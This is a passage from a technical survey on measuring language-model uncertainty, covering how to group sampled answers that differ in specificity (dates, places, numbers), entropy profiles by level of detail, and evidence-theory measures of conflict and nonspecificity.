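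Chejarla rated 16 of the 200 merges as clearly wrong and another nine as debatable. Ten of the 16 joined short proper nouns that mean different things, such as "bagpuss" and "casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi". Given the sample size, the true rate of clearly wrong merges could plausibly be from 5% to 13%, and Chejarla was the only rater. The classifier was small because a larger model was too slow for the 297,463 pairs in the experiment. Using it instead of plain text matching lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement. Chejarla did not test whether the wrong merges caused the drop, but a weak entailment model may well do worse than plain text matching on very short answers.

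Most of the errors that Lamb and colleagues found went the other way. Their classifier separated refusals that conveyed the same lack of information in different words, so it makes sense to detect refusals separately, before any entailment test. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that false splits make a model look less confident than it is, and false merges make it look more confident. The same paper wrongly cites the 94% as evidence that prompted models group answers reliably. Lamb and colleagues checked a trained classifier, using a prompted model, Claude 4.5, as the first auditor.

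All of these checks test whether a judge can recognize equivalent answers. A judge that confuses nested answers with conflicting ones could still get a perfect score, because in both cases the two answers belong in separate groups. This is the error that matters most for the year and the exact date, but its rate is unknown, so developers have to estimate it themselves. They could take a hundred or so non-equivalent pairs from their own system, label them by hand as nested, conflicting or compatible, and compare these labels with the judge's.

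### Dates, places and numbers

For some kinds of answer, a program can work out the relation without a language model. A date parser can turn each answer into a range of days, so that "1998" becomes 1 January to 31 December 1998. Two answers are equivalent if their ranges are identical, nested if one range lies inside the other, and conflicting if the ranges share no day. If the ranges overlap only in part, like "1998" and "the winter of 1998–99", the answers are merely compatible. Comparing ranges takes almost no compute and makes no logical errors.

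Chejarla specifies a looser rule that treats a missing month or day as a wildcard. Under this rule, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those dates do not match each other. Groups built from such matches can therefore depend on the order in which the answers arrive. The rule also discards precision, as Chejarla acknowledges, because a year and an exact date count as agreeing. Ranges avoid this loss because they record which answer lies inside the other. Chejarla did not test the rule in any experiment, so its effect on an uncertainty measure is unknown.

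Parsers fail when they misread the text. "1/10/1998" is 1 October in Britain and 10 January in the United States, "the late 1990s" has no agreed first day, and "announced in 1996, launched in 1998" contains two dates, only one of which answers the question. Numbers are also difficult because people use round ones loosely. In *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), the linguist Peter Lasersohn discusses the sentence "Mary arrived at three o'clock", which speakers accept even if she arrived slightly later. Similarly, "nine million" and "8.9 million" conflict as exact numbers, but most people would take the first as a rounded version of the second. A parser can allow for this by reading a round number as a range, but someone has to decide how wide to make it.

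For places, a program can look up both names in a hierarchy and check whether one lies inside the other, as San Diego lies in California and California in the United States. The main problem is coverage. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, on a test set of answers about people, places and other entities, and it could assign a level to only 17.61% of them. They also criticise a benchmark derived from Wikidata, a much larger public database, for ranking Mexico as more fine-grained than Colombia. That ranking is irrelevant to nesting, because neither country contains the other, so they are conflicting answers to the question of where someone was born.

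Even a perfect hierarchy is not enough to determine whether one answer entails another, because that also depends on the question. If the question is where someone was born, "San Diego" entails "California". But if the question is where a company has never had an office, "California" entails "San Diego", and the larger place is the more specific answer because it rules out more. If the question is which place has about 1.4 million inhabitants, the two answers conflict.

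### Why the question has to be part of the test

The encephalitis error that Farquhar and colleagues reported is a case of this kind. The central nervous system consists of the brain and the spinal cord, so an inflammation of the brain is also an inflammation within the central nervous system, which suggests that the answers are nested. But the question was what encephalitis is an inflammation of, and a strict examiner would accept only "brain", which would make the answers conflict. Either "nested" or "conflicting" is a defensible label, but the system wrongly treated the answers as equivalent. If the question had been which kind of specialist treats encephalitis, a system could have ignored the difference between the brain and the central nervous system without harm.

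Such cases may be rare. The classifier that McCabe and colleagues tested was given only the answers, yet it agreed with a person about as often as the prompted model, which also received the question. In their main experiments, however, they asked for complete sentences, which tend to repeat much of the question. Leaving out the question is riskier with one-word answers, which do not repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues found that judging whether two answers share a meaning is generally much easier for a model than answering the original question, but they strongly recommend checking real examples from the intended use.

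A prompt can also leave the level of detail open by accident. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply to them. If five answers recommend ibuprofen and the other five recommend naproxen, the entropy is zero under the first instruction and one bit under the second. *Calibrated?* accepts that several groupings can be valid depending on the "level of abstraction", and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That standard is too loose when the entropy will be used to decide whether a person checks the answer. The prompt should state which level counts, because a prescription has to name one drug, while a question about how a treatment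 works may need only the class.

### Specificity is not entailment

Comparing how specific two answers are cannot replace the entailment test. Nested answers always differ in specificity, but so do some answers that conflict, such as "5 March 1997" and "1998".

*Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) reports a study, conducted with Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch, that annotated the same sentence pairs for specificity and entailment. The 520 pairs were about education, technology and language. Ten crowdworkers judged each pair for each relation, in separate tasks so that one judgement would not influence another, and a relation counted as present if at least six of them saw it. One sentence was more specific than the other in 381 pairs, and 62% of those pairs had no entailment in either direction. The correlation between specificity and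 entailment was −0.01. Of the contradictory pairs, 63% also differed in specificity.

The crowdworkers did not use "specific" in the strict sense of how much a sentence rules out. They saw a difference in specificity in 72% of the pairs whose sentences entailed each other, and such sentences rule out the same things. They probably judged how much detail a sentence contained, and they agreed less about specificity than about any other yes-or-no relation in the study. The sentences were also not answers to a common question, so the 62% does not estimate how often two sampled answers will differ in specificity without being nested. It is still good evidence that a judgement of specificity cannot replace a test of entailment.

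In the study, the crowdworkers judged 52% of the pairs with entailment in only one direction to be paraphrases, meaning that the two sentences had approximately the same content. If language models judge similarly, a prompt asking whether two answers "mean the same thing" will lead them to merge many nested pairs. Asking about each direction separately keeps those answers separate.

#### Granuscore

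Ellinger and colleagues offer a way to measure how coarse an answer is, even when the answer appears in no database. They call this granularity, the level at which a text refers to things. Granularity differs slightly from specificity. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" is more specific than "The skateboarder won the competition" because it rules out more, but both refer to the same person and event at the same level.

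Granuscore first splits a text into noun phrases and similar units. An existing model then places each unit in a space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones farther out. The distance from the centre is a good indicator of granularity on its own, but the method also compares each unit with 999 randomly chosen reference entities. A set of decision trees, trained on answers to the same questions at different levels of detail, combines these measurements into one number. The final score is a percentile among about 119,000 English noun concepts, and low scores mean fine detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the same sentence with "California" scores 40, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

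When two answers to the same question differ in specificity, Granuscore puts them in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 82% for a prompted GPT-4.1 mini. Counting words does hardly better than chance. Granuscore's accuracy falls to 84% for answers to unrelated questions, which is still good given that it may have to compare a profession with a state. A language model generated the levels that define the right order, and the researchers did not compare the scores directly with human judgements of granularity. Such judgements would be an uncertain standard, since Ellinger and Groh found in other work that annotators agree only moderately about granularity.

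Granuscore cannot replace an entailment test, because two cities can have the same granularity and still be conflicting answers. It is more useful for checking the test's results. If a classifier reports that "California" entails "San Diego" as a birthplace, but Granuscore rates "San Diego" as much finer, the classifier has probably reversed the direction.

### What a vague answer shows

Correct labels identify "1998" and "1 October 1998" as nested, but they don't explain why some samples leave out the day. There are at least three possible reasons. The model may be unable to produce the day reliably. It may be able to produce the day but be answering briefly. Or it may have interpreted "when" as a request for the year.

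People face the same problem with each other. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that listeners interpret what they hear by assuming that speakers cooperate. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (the maxim of quantity), and they don't say things for which they lack evidence (the maxim of quality). In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France wants to visit a friend, asks where the friend lives, and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". This is less than the traveller needs, so the traveller concludes that the speaker does not know the town and could not be more precise without guessing.

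The conclusion depends on how much detail the question requires. If the traveller had only wanted to know whether the friend lived near Paris, the same reply would have been enough, and we could not have inferred from it what else the speaker knew. It is unclear how much detail "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" requires, so "1998" is compatible with all three explanations.

People also leave out detail that they have. For *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time* (2002), Jean-Baptiste van der Henst, Laure Carles and Dan Sperber had experimenters ask strangers in public places for the time. Many people whose digital watches showed the exact minute still rounded to a multiple of five. They were more precise when the person asking wanted to set a watch.

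Grice's reasoning is weaker for language models, because it assumes a speaker who becomes vaguer when unsure. Ellinger and colleagues note that people often do this, but found little sign of it in the models they tested on 16,689 questions. Wrong answers had a mean Granuscore of 66.0 and correct ones 69.6. Lower scores mean more specific answers, so the wrong answers were slightly more specific on average. They suggest that models often match the level of detail the question implies, however confident they are. The averages do not prove this, since the questions that models got wrong were also more specific. But they give no reason to treat a more specific answer as a sign that the model is more likely to know.

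### Asking again at a fixed level

Someone who wants to know why an answer is vague can ask the model again and state the level of detail.

1. Rewrite the question so that only one level of detail will do, for example "On what day, month and year did BSkyB launch its digital service?"
2. Put it to the model several times, each time in a new conversation so that the earlier answer has no influence, and allow "I don't know" as a reply.
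3. See whether the new answers agree with one another, and whether they entail the vague answer.

Suppose nine of ten new answers are "1 October 1998" and one is "1 September 1998". The entropy is 0.47 bits. The model could evidently give the day all along, so its earlier answers of "1998" were either brief or replies to a less demanding reading of the question. If instead the ten answers are spread evenly over five different days in 1998, the entropy is 2.32 bits. The model is then guessing the day, although its answers still agree on the year. If all five days are in October, asking for the month would show that the answers agree on that too.

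This is the repeated sampling that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, except that the level of detail is fixed, so answers can no longer differ only in how detailed they are.

The test separates ignorance from the other two explanations but does not separate those two from each other. Repeating the original question without any instruction to be brief can do that. If the exact dates now appear, brevity was the reason. The distinction matters for writing a better prompt but matters little for measuring uncertainty, because the model could give the day in either case.

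Agreement in the second round still does not prove that the answer is true. A model that has to name a day may choose a conventional one, such as 1 January, every time. Chejarla tested eight models on two sets of short-answer questions. When a model's main answer was wrong, a new sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer 46% of the time on one set and 41% on the other. These rates fell to 37% and 27% with a reworded prompt, and to 22% and 19% with a model from a different family. Asking a second model the fixed-level question as well is therefore a stronger check than drawing more samples from the first.

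Asking again roughly doubles the number of samples, so it is worthwhile only when the first round contains nested answers and the user needs the finer level of detail. It also makes answers easier to compare, because when every answer names a single day, any two are either equivalent or conflicting, as semantic entropy assumes.

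## Grouping answers before computing entropy

Once every pair of answers has a label, an entropy-based measure needs a rule for grouping the answers. Strict grouping merges only equivalent answers. A looser rule, called "non-defeating", also merges nested ones. Common-level grouping first reduces every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year, then merges those that match.

The ten invented BSkyB samples (the date example, from here on) do not show all the differences between these rules, because every answer within 1998 is compatible with every other. A second invented set, the two-dates example, does. In it, the model answers "1 October 1998" four times, "5 March 1998" four times and "1998" twice. All ten answers agree on the year, but the eight that name a day are split evenly between two dates. A good measure should be able to capture both facts.

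### Strict grouping

An advantage of strict grouping is that equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A program can therefore compare a new answer with only one member of each group, whichever member that is, and the order of the answers does not matter. Farquhar and colleagues give this reason for using each group's first member. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) rely on the same property in *Propaganda AI*, and the pseudocode in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) also compares each new answer with only one member per group.

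The guarantee assumes a perfect judge of entailment. Hoche and colleagues tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The mean similarity was only 0.29, although a good judge should score such pairs close to 1. Lamb and colleagues found that standard entailment models made the opposite error with dates, often matching neighbouring days such as 19 and 20 December 1988. They now convert every date to a year-month-day string before grouping. They also convert number words to digits, because the models failed to match "20" with "twenty".

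Even with a perfect judge, strict grouping splits the two-dates example into groups of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.52 bits. This is less than the 1.72 bits of the date example, in which nine of ten samples are compatible. So strict grouping ranks the model that is guessing the day as more certain.

How much harm this does depends on what the entropy is for. Min and colleagues look for models that answer questions on sensitive topics with suspicious uniformity, so low entropy is the warning sign. They sample six responses to each prompt and flag a model only if its entropy is at most 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) and most other models disagree with it. A single response in its own group raises the entropy to 0.45 nats (0.65 bits), so a model escapes the flag if one response is separated from the rest because of an extra detail. Consistent with this, the number of flagged cases stays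 at 14 for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 nats and rises to 17 at 0.5. The researchers reviewed all the high-suspicion cases by hand and found no systematic grouping errors, but they checked only a sample of the unflagged cases, where this error would appear.

### The non-defeating rule

The looser rule comes from the same 2024 paper as the BSkyB failure. Farquhar and colleagues used it in a separate experiment in which GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people and the researchers checked 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. They used a DeBERTa classifier to test for entailment because it led to better detection of false claims on their training data, but it missed slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5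 or GPT-4. To make up for this, they merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

So the rule began as a repair for a judge that sometimes misses one direction of an equivalence. An equivalent pair with one missed direction looks the same as a nested pair, so the rule can't merge equivalent pairs like this without also merging nested ones. That would have helped with the BSkyB question, where the three printed samples would have formed one group, with zero entropy and no false alarm. The rule also works well on the date example. The nine answers within 1998 are all equivalent or nested, so they form one group in any order, "1999" forms another, and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

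The direction of entailment matters when checking a particular claim, but the rule does not account for it. Suppose the biography dates an event to 1998, and the three new answers are "1 October 1998", "5 March 1998" and "1998". All three support the claim, so merging them with it is reasonable. Now suppose the biography gives the date as "1 October 1998" and all three new answers are "1998". The rule again produces one group, so the entropy is zero bits, although only the claim itself supports the day. A confabulated detail would pass this check whenever the new answers were too vague to contradict it. The method clearly beat its baselines on the biographies, and Farquhar and colleagues asked for answers as short as possible, which may have limited such cases. They do not report how many there were.

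#### An attempt on longer texts

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tried the non-defeating rule for a different reason. To measure how much language models' advice varied, they asked five models to advise a president during a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan and drew 20 free-form responses in each simulation. They first calculated the share of response pairs that fell into different groups under strict grouping. This share was so high everywhere that they could not tell models or experiments apart, because each response ran to several sentences and nearly every one contained some information that the others lacked.

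They then switched to the non-defeating rule, but the scores stayed just as high because the rule merges two responses only if at least one entails the other, and most pairs were neutral in both directions. For example, one response might recommend talks and more ships, while another recommends talks and a ship's withdrawal to port. They eventually dropped grouping and used BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. Their experience suggests that a looser rule helps only when one answer is a more detailed version of another, as with dates. Longer answers need to be broken into single claims first, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the biographies.

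#### Why the order of the samples matters

A worse problem in the two-dates example is that contradictory answers can end up in the same group. Suppose "1998" is the first sample. It starts a group, and the program compares every later answer with it. "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" both join because each entails "1998" and does not contradict it. All ten samples end up in one group and the entropy is zero, even though eight of them are split evenly between two dates that cannot both be right.

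If a precise date such as 1 October comes first, the two "1998" samples join its group, while "5 March 1998" contradicts the first member and starts a second group. The groups' shares are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Because two of the ten samples are vague, shuffling them at random means that, for the same model, the measure indicates complete certainty one time in five and nearly the uncertainty of a coin toss the other four times.

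Comparing a new answer with only one member of a group is safe when grouping by equivalence but not when grouping by compatibility, because compatibility is not transitive. "1 October 1998" is compatible with "1998", and "1998" is compatible with "5 March 1998", but the two full dates are not compatible with each other.

Merging answers along chains makes the problem worse. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, links answers that entail each other and then merges all answers connected by a chain of links, with a filter against contradictions. Chaining is sound for strict equivalence. But if it were combined with the non-defeating rule and no filter, "1998" would connect the two dates in every order, and the entropy would always be zero.

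A more careful program could compare each new answer with every member of a group and add it only if it conflicts with none of them. That keeps the two dates apart and gives 0.97 bits in every order. But the vague samples still join whichever date appeared first. With five samples for October, three for March and two for "1998", the groups have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 if October appears first, which gives 0.88 bits, and 0.5 and 0.5 if March does, which gives 1 bit. The difference is small, but the program has also counted two samples toward a particular day when they give only the year. "1998" fits both dates equally well, and no division of the samples into separate groups can represent that.

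### Reducing answers to a common level

Common-level grouping avoids the problem by first choosing how specific the answers should be. If the user wants the year, a program reduces every answer to its year and groups the matches. The date example becomes nine samples of 1998 and one of 1999, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The two-dates example becomes ten samples of 1998, with an entropy of zero. This zero is correct for the year, which is all it covers. The non-defeating rule can also return zero for these ten samples, but its zero appears to cover the whole answer.

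Answers that match at a given level are equivalent at that level, so matching is transitive again and the order of the samples no longer matters. The method needs a hierarchy of levels, however. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, built one for the birth and death dates of 1,640 well-known people. A rule-based parser reads each date and derives every coarser value it implies. For places, they used a language model to find the name and Wikidata to look up the region, country and continent. They did not attempt the same for a broader set of questions with answers such as "a Scottish novelist", because each type of question would have needed its own extraction and matching rules.

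Their results suggest how often an answer is wrong only in its finer detail. Ministral 3 3B, a small open-weight model, gave a correct date 38% of the time. When they cut its more precise answers back to the year, accuracy rose to 75%. Cutting detail can't lower accuracy, but a gain of 36 percentage points is large. Part of the gain comes from the grading, which counts a full date as wrong when the reference gives only a year or a century. The results also come from single answers rather than repeated samples. Still, a measure based only on full dates would miss a good deal of correct information about years.

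The level of detail used to group answers should depend on what the user needs, not on the samples. If the vaguest answer set the level, a single "in the 1990s" would reduce all the others to the decade, and the conflict between "1998" and "1999" would disappear. Grouping by level can also separate answers that are close together. If half the samples are "31 December 1998" and half are "1 January 1999", the entropy by year is one bit, although the answers are one day apart.

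Answers coarser than the chosen level cause a more serious problem. At the level of the day, the two-dates example has eight samples that name a day and two that do not. Keeping those two as a separate group reproduces strict grouping, with an entropy of 1.52 bits. Leaving them out gives 1 bit, which is reasonable for an even split between two dates. But leaving out vague samples works badly in the date example. Only four of its ten samples name a day, and all four name 1 October 1998, so the entropy is zero. The sample "1999" is left out because it gives no day, even though it contradicts those four.

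### A profile by level

The way to keep "1999" in the calculation is to go down one level at a time and use each sample as far as it reaches. The chain rule for entropy makes this possible. If each fine answer belongs to exactly one coarse answer, as each day belongs to one year, then

$$H(\text{fine}) = H(\text{coarse}) + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{fine} \mid c).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty left about the fine answer once the coarse answer $c$ is known, weighted by the probability of each $c$. Applying the rule twice shows that the uncertainty about a full date is the sum of the uncertainty about the year, about the month given the year, and about the day given the year and month.

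The chain rule can separate other parts of uncertainty as well. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) applies it to whole texts, splitting a model's total uncertainty into uncertainty about a text's length and uncertainty about its content given that length. Uncertainty about answers can be split similarly, into variation in how much detail they give and disagreement among those with the same amount of detail. In the date example, 1.36 of the 1.72 bits then come from variation in detail and 0.36 from disagreement. This split is easy to compute but can miss conflicts, because it compares answers only with others at the same level of detail. Five samples of "1 October 1998" and five of "1999" would show no disagreement, although the two dates conflict.

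Splitting by the content of the answers avoids this. In the date example, it divides the 1.72 bits into 0.47 bits for the year and 1.25 bits for everything else, which is the 1.39 bits of variation within 1998 weighted by 0.9. But this calculation still treats "no month given" as a separate month. A profile by level removes these samples once they stop being informative and reports how many it removed. A sample is silent at a level if it reaches the level above but gives no value at this one.

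| Level | Date example | Silent | Two-dates example | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.47 bits | 0 of 10 | 0 bits | 0 of 10 |
| Month, given 1998 | 0 bits | 4 of 9 | 1 bit | 2 of 10 |
| Day, given the month | 0 bits | 1 of 5 | 0 bits | 0 of 8 |

The profile shows where the samples disagree, which a single number does not. In the date example, all the disagreement is about the year, and the samples that give more detail agree on that detail. In the two-dates example, the samples agree on the year but disagree on the month. The day adds no further disagreement because each month comes with only one day. A user who needs only the year can stop at the first row. One who needs the full date adds up all three rows and gets 0.47 bits for the date example and 1 bit for the two-dates example, which corrects the earlier ranking.

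The table is missing the branch for 1999 because the only sample for that year gives no month, so the uncertainty about the month can't be estimated. This matters little because the branch has a weight of only 0.1 and would add just 0.36 bits to the total even if all twelve months were equally likely. When no sample gives a value at a level, though, the entry should be blank. For example, ten samples of "1998" provide no evidence about the month, and printing zero would wrongly imply that the month is certain.

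Readers also need the number of silent samples to judge how reliable an entropy of zero is. In the date example, the zero for the month is based on five samples. A model that names a different month 45% of the time would still produce five Octobers in a row about once in twenty tries.

### When silent samples can be ignored

Removing silent samples amounts to assuming that they would have been distributed like the others if they had gone into more detail. Statisticians have a precise condition for this. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, call data coarse when an observer learns only that a value lies in some set, and does not learn the value itself. Rounded, censored and missing data are all special cases. Coarse data are coarsened at random if the chance of observing a given set is the same for every exact value in that set:

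$$P(\text{observe } A \mid x) = P(\text{observe } A \mid x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in } A.$$

For sampled answers, $A$ is the vague answer and $x$ is the exact answer the model would have given if required to give one. The condition holds for "1998" if the model is as likely to shorten "1 October 1998" to "1998" as it is to shorten "5 March 1998" or any other date in that year. The samples that name a month are then representative, so leaving out those that give only the year does not bias the result towards any month. Dividing the year-only samples among the months in proportion to the samples that name them also introduces no bias. In the two-dates example, one year-only sample goes to October and one to March, and the entropy of the month is still 1 bit. A model that was told to be brief and leaves out the day and month at random would satisfy the condition.

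A model that gives vague answers because it is uncertain may well violate it. Suppose a model that had to name a month in 1998 would say October in five of nine samples and four other months once each. Suppose also that it gives the month only when October comes up, because that is the only month it has any real association with, and otherwise answers "1998". The nine samples would look like those in the date example, with five giving October and four giving no month. The profile would show zero bits for the month instead of the true 1.88, because vague answers would have replaced all the samples that named other months.

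*Ignorability and Coarse Data: Some Biomedical Examples* states a second condition, that the parameters of the data and those of the coarsening process be distinct. This means that how often answers are vague must carry no information about how widely the exact answers are spread. This condition can fail even if the first holds. For example, a model might give vague answers more often on questions where it is guessing, but be equally likely to do so whichever date it would otherwise have given. The proportions among the samples that name a date would still be right on average, but few such samples would be left, and the profile would omit a useful clue, the high rate of vague answers.

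Whether models behave like this depends on their training. Ordinary models showed little sign of it in the Granuscore experiments, but Ellinger and Groh tried to train models to do it. They drew 20 answers to each question about a person, found the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers shared, and trained the model to give that value. On three other sets of questions, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer than the original model when the original had been less confident. According to one automatic judge, the odds of a coarser answer were 1.31 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence in the weakest case, and 11.26 times as high in the strongest.

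These figures compare different questions, so they are more relevant to the second condition than to the first. They don't show whether a model is selectively vague across its answers to one question. But this kind of training is designed to make a silent sample a sign of doubt, so a measure that ignores silent samples in a model trained this way discards that information.

The rule that Ellinger and Groh used to choose their training targets counts a missing detail as disagreement, whereas the profile counts it as agreement. Under their rule, a value needs the support of 80% of all samples, so a sample that omits the month counts against every month. In the date example, "1998" passes with nine samples of ten, but "October 1998" fails with five, even though every sample that names a month names October. The profile assumes that the other four samples supporting "1998" would have agreed on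 October. The 80% rule is too strict if the model omitted the month only to be brief, and the profile is too generous if the model omitted it because it was uncertain. Asking again at a fixed level of detail makes it possible to measure agreement instead of assuming either answer. If that takes too much compute, it is safer to use the profile's zeros only where few samples omit the detail.

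## Treating a vague answer as a set of possibilities

The profile by level assumes that samples giving only the year would have followed the same pattern as the others if they had been more specific. Evidence theory avoids this assumption by treating "1998" as the set of 365 days the answer leaves open and keeping the answer's weight on the whole set instead of dividing it among the days.

The theory is also known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster set it out in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book, according to Gordon and Shortliffe's *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Engineers use it, for example, to combine readings from several sensors.

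### Mass, belief and plausibility

Evidence theory starts from a list of possibilities, called the frame, exactly one of which is true. The frame plays the same role as Levi's partition. A probability distribution divides a total of one among individual possibilities, whereas evidence theory can assign a share, called a mass, to any set of possibilities. For sampled answers, the simplest choice is to give each answer a mass equal to its share of the samples. In the date example, the masses are 0.4 for the single day 1 October 1998, 0.1 for the set of 31 days in October 1998, 0.4 for the set of 365 days in 1998, and 0.1 for the set of 365 days in 1999.

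Two quantities follow for any statement $A$:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

Belief in $A$ is the total mass of all answers that entail $A$, so for sampled answers it equals support. Plausibility is the total mass of all answers compatible with $A$.

| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
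| "October 1998" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| "5 March 1998" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "1999" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gap between the two columns shows how much the vague samples leave undecided. October's share would have been 0.9 if the four samples of "1998" had all named October, and 0.5 if they had all named other months. The profile by level in effect assumes the first case. Evidence theory gives the range from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less informative than a single number but correct in both cases.

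A mass on "1998" records how specific a sampled answer was, but not why it wasn't more specific. In *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) conclude that one must decide what such masses mean before choosing a measure for them, and the same applies here.

### Conflict and nonspecificity

Evidence theorists usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty, conflict and nonspecificity. A well-known measure of conflict comes from a 1983 paper by Yager, in *Entropy and Specificity in a Mathematical Theory of Evidence*:

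$$\text{conflict} = -\sum_A m(A)\,\log_2 \mathrm{Pl}(A).$$

This is the entropy formula with plausibility in place of probability inside the logarithm. An answer contributes nothing if it is compatible with every other answer, and more as more answers contradict it. When all answers are exact and mutually exclusive, plausibility equals probability and the formula gives ordinary entropy.

In the date example, the nine samples within 1998 each have a plausibility of 0.9, and the sample "1999" has a plausibility of 0.1. The conflict is therefore $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32$, or 0.47 bits, the same as the uncertainty about the year. In the two-dates example, each exact date has a plausibility of 0.6 and "1998" has a plausibility of 1, so the conflict is $0.8 \times 0.74$, or 0.59 bits. Unlike strict grouping, this measure ranks the model that is guessing the day as more uncertain.

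Conflict is also easy to compute. For each answer, a program needs only the share of samples that do not contradict it, which it can calculate from the pairwise labels without a calendar or groups. The order of the samples does not matter. However, the formula compares answers only in pairs, so it does not detect when three answers are compatible in pairs but not all together. For example, "January or February", "February or March" and "January or March" have zero conflict, though no month fits all three. Dates and places rarely cause this problem, because two values from one hierarchy are either nested or in conflict.

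For nonspecificity, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed in 1987 to average the logarithm of the number of possibilities that each answer leaves open:

$$\text{nonspecificity} = \sum_A m(A)\,\log_2 |A|.$$

An exact date leaves one day open and contributes zero bits. "October 1998" leaves 31 days, or 4.95 bits, and a year leaves 365 days, or 8.51 bits. The date example comes to 4.75 bits ($0.1 \times 4.95 + 0.5 \times 8.51$), and the two-dates example comes to 1.70 bits.

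Nonspecificity is the counterpart of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content in bits. If the launch could have been on any of 3,650 days, an exact date has 11.83 bits of content, and the answers in the date example average 4.75 bits less. Widening the range of years changes content but not nonspecificity, because the formula for nonspecificity does not include the total number of possibilities.

Nonspecificity depends on the unit used to count the possibilities. It is 1.79 bits for the date example and 0.72 bits for the two-dates example when counted in months, and zero for both when counted in years. As with common-level grouping, the unit should match what the user needs.

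Yager also defined a measure of specificity, which averages $1/|A|$, whereas Dubois and Prade average a logarithm. With $|A|$ counted in days, exact dates score 1, ten copies of "October 1998" score 0.03, and ten copies of "1998" score 0.003. The measure therefore barely separates a month from a year, just as the share-excluded measure of content barely separated a month from a day.

#### Dilution

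A model can have low conflict without knowing the answer, because vague samples dilute the disagreement among precise ones. For example, a model might split its exact answers evenly between 1 October 1998 and 5 March 1998, yet have low conflict because it usually gives only the year.

| Share of samples that say "1998" | Conflict | Nonspecificity in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
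| 20% | 0.59 bits | 1.70 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits | 4.26 bits |
| 80% | 0.03 bits | 6.81 bits |

In the last row, the samples that name a day contradict each other, yet the conflict is only 0.03 bits. Each vague sample lowers the conflict by taking mass away from the contradictory dates and by raising the plausibility of both, since it is compatible with each. The low figure is correct because most of the samples agree with one another, but it doesn't measure confidence in the day.

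The two numbers therefore have to appear together. If both are low, the samples agree on a precise answer. If conflict is low and nonspecificity is high, the samples agree on little more than the coarse answer, and finding out what the model knows requires asking again at a fixed level of detail. High conflict is a warning whatever the nonspecificity. When the answers form a hierarchy of levels, the profile by level is more informative. It gives one bit for the month in every row of the table, along with the number of silent samples. Conflict and nonspecificity are useful when the answers do not fall into neat levels.

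### Attempts at a single total

Many evidence theorists have wanted one number for total uncertainty. Pellegrini and Brunelli review 65 measures, 43 of them from the past ten years. In 1988 María Teresa Lamata and Serafín Moral proposed the first measure that covered both sources of uncertainty, adding Yager's measure of conflict to Dubois and Prade's measure of nonspecificity.

The sum of nonspecificity and conflict, counted in days, is 5.22 bits for the date example and 2.29 for the two-dates example. This makes the first model look more than twice as uncertain, although all of its samples that name a day name the same one. Nonspecificity dominates the sum because a single year-only answer can contribute 8.51 bits per unit of mass. Adding the two also treats one bit of conflict as equal to one bit of nonspecificity, and nothing in the samples supports that. Pellegrini and Brunelli also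 question, on formal grounds, the requirement that total uncertainty be such a sum.

Dezert and Tchamova (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments*, are much harsher. They set four conditions for a measure of total uncertainty:

- It is zero when all the mass is on one possibility.
- Under total ignorance, when all the mass is on the whole frame, it increases with the number of possibilities.
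- It equals Shannon's entropy when every mass is on a single possibility.
- Total ignorance scores higher than anything else.

Only five of 45 measures passed, and even those five were judged poorly justified. Yager's conflict fails because it is zero under total ignorance, however large the frame. Nonspecificity fails because it is zero for exact answers even when they all differ. These failures matter little if both measures are reported together, since neither then has to capture all the uncertainty.

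The last condition is doubtful for sampled answers. Suppose one model always answers "1998" and another gives each day of 1998 equally often. Lamata and Moral's sum is 8.51 bits for both. Dezert and Tchamova would require the first model to score higher, because they consider a source that commits to nothing the most ignorant possible. But the first model may just be answering briefly, whereas the second model's answers show that it cannot identify the day.

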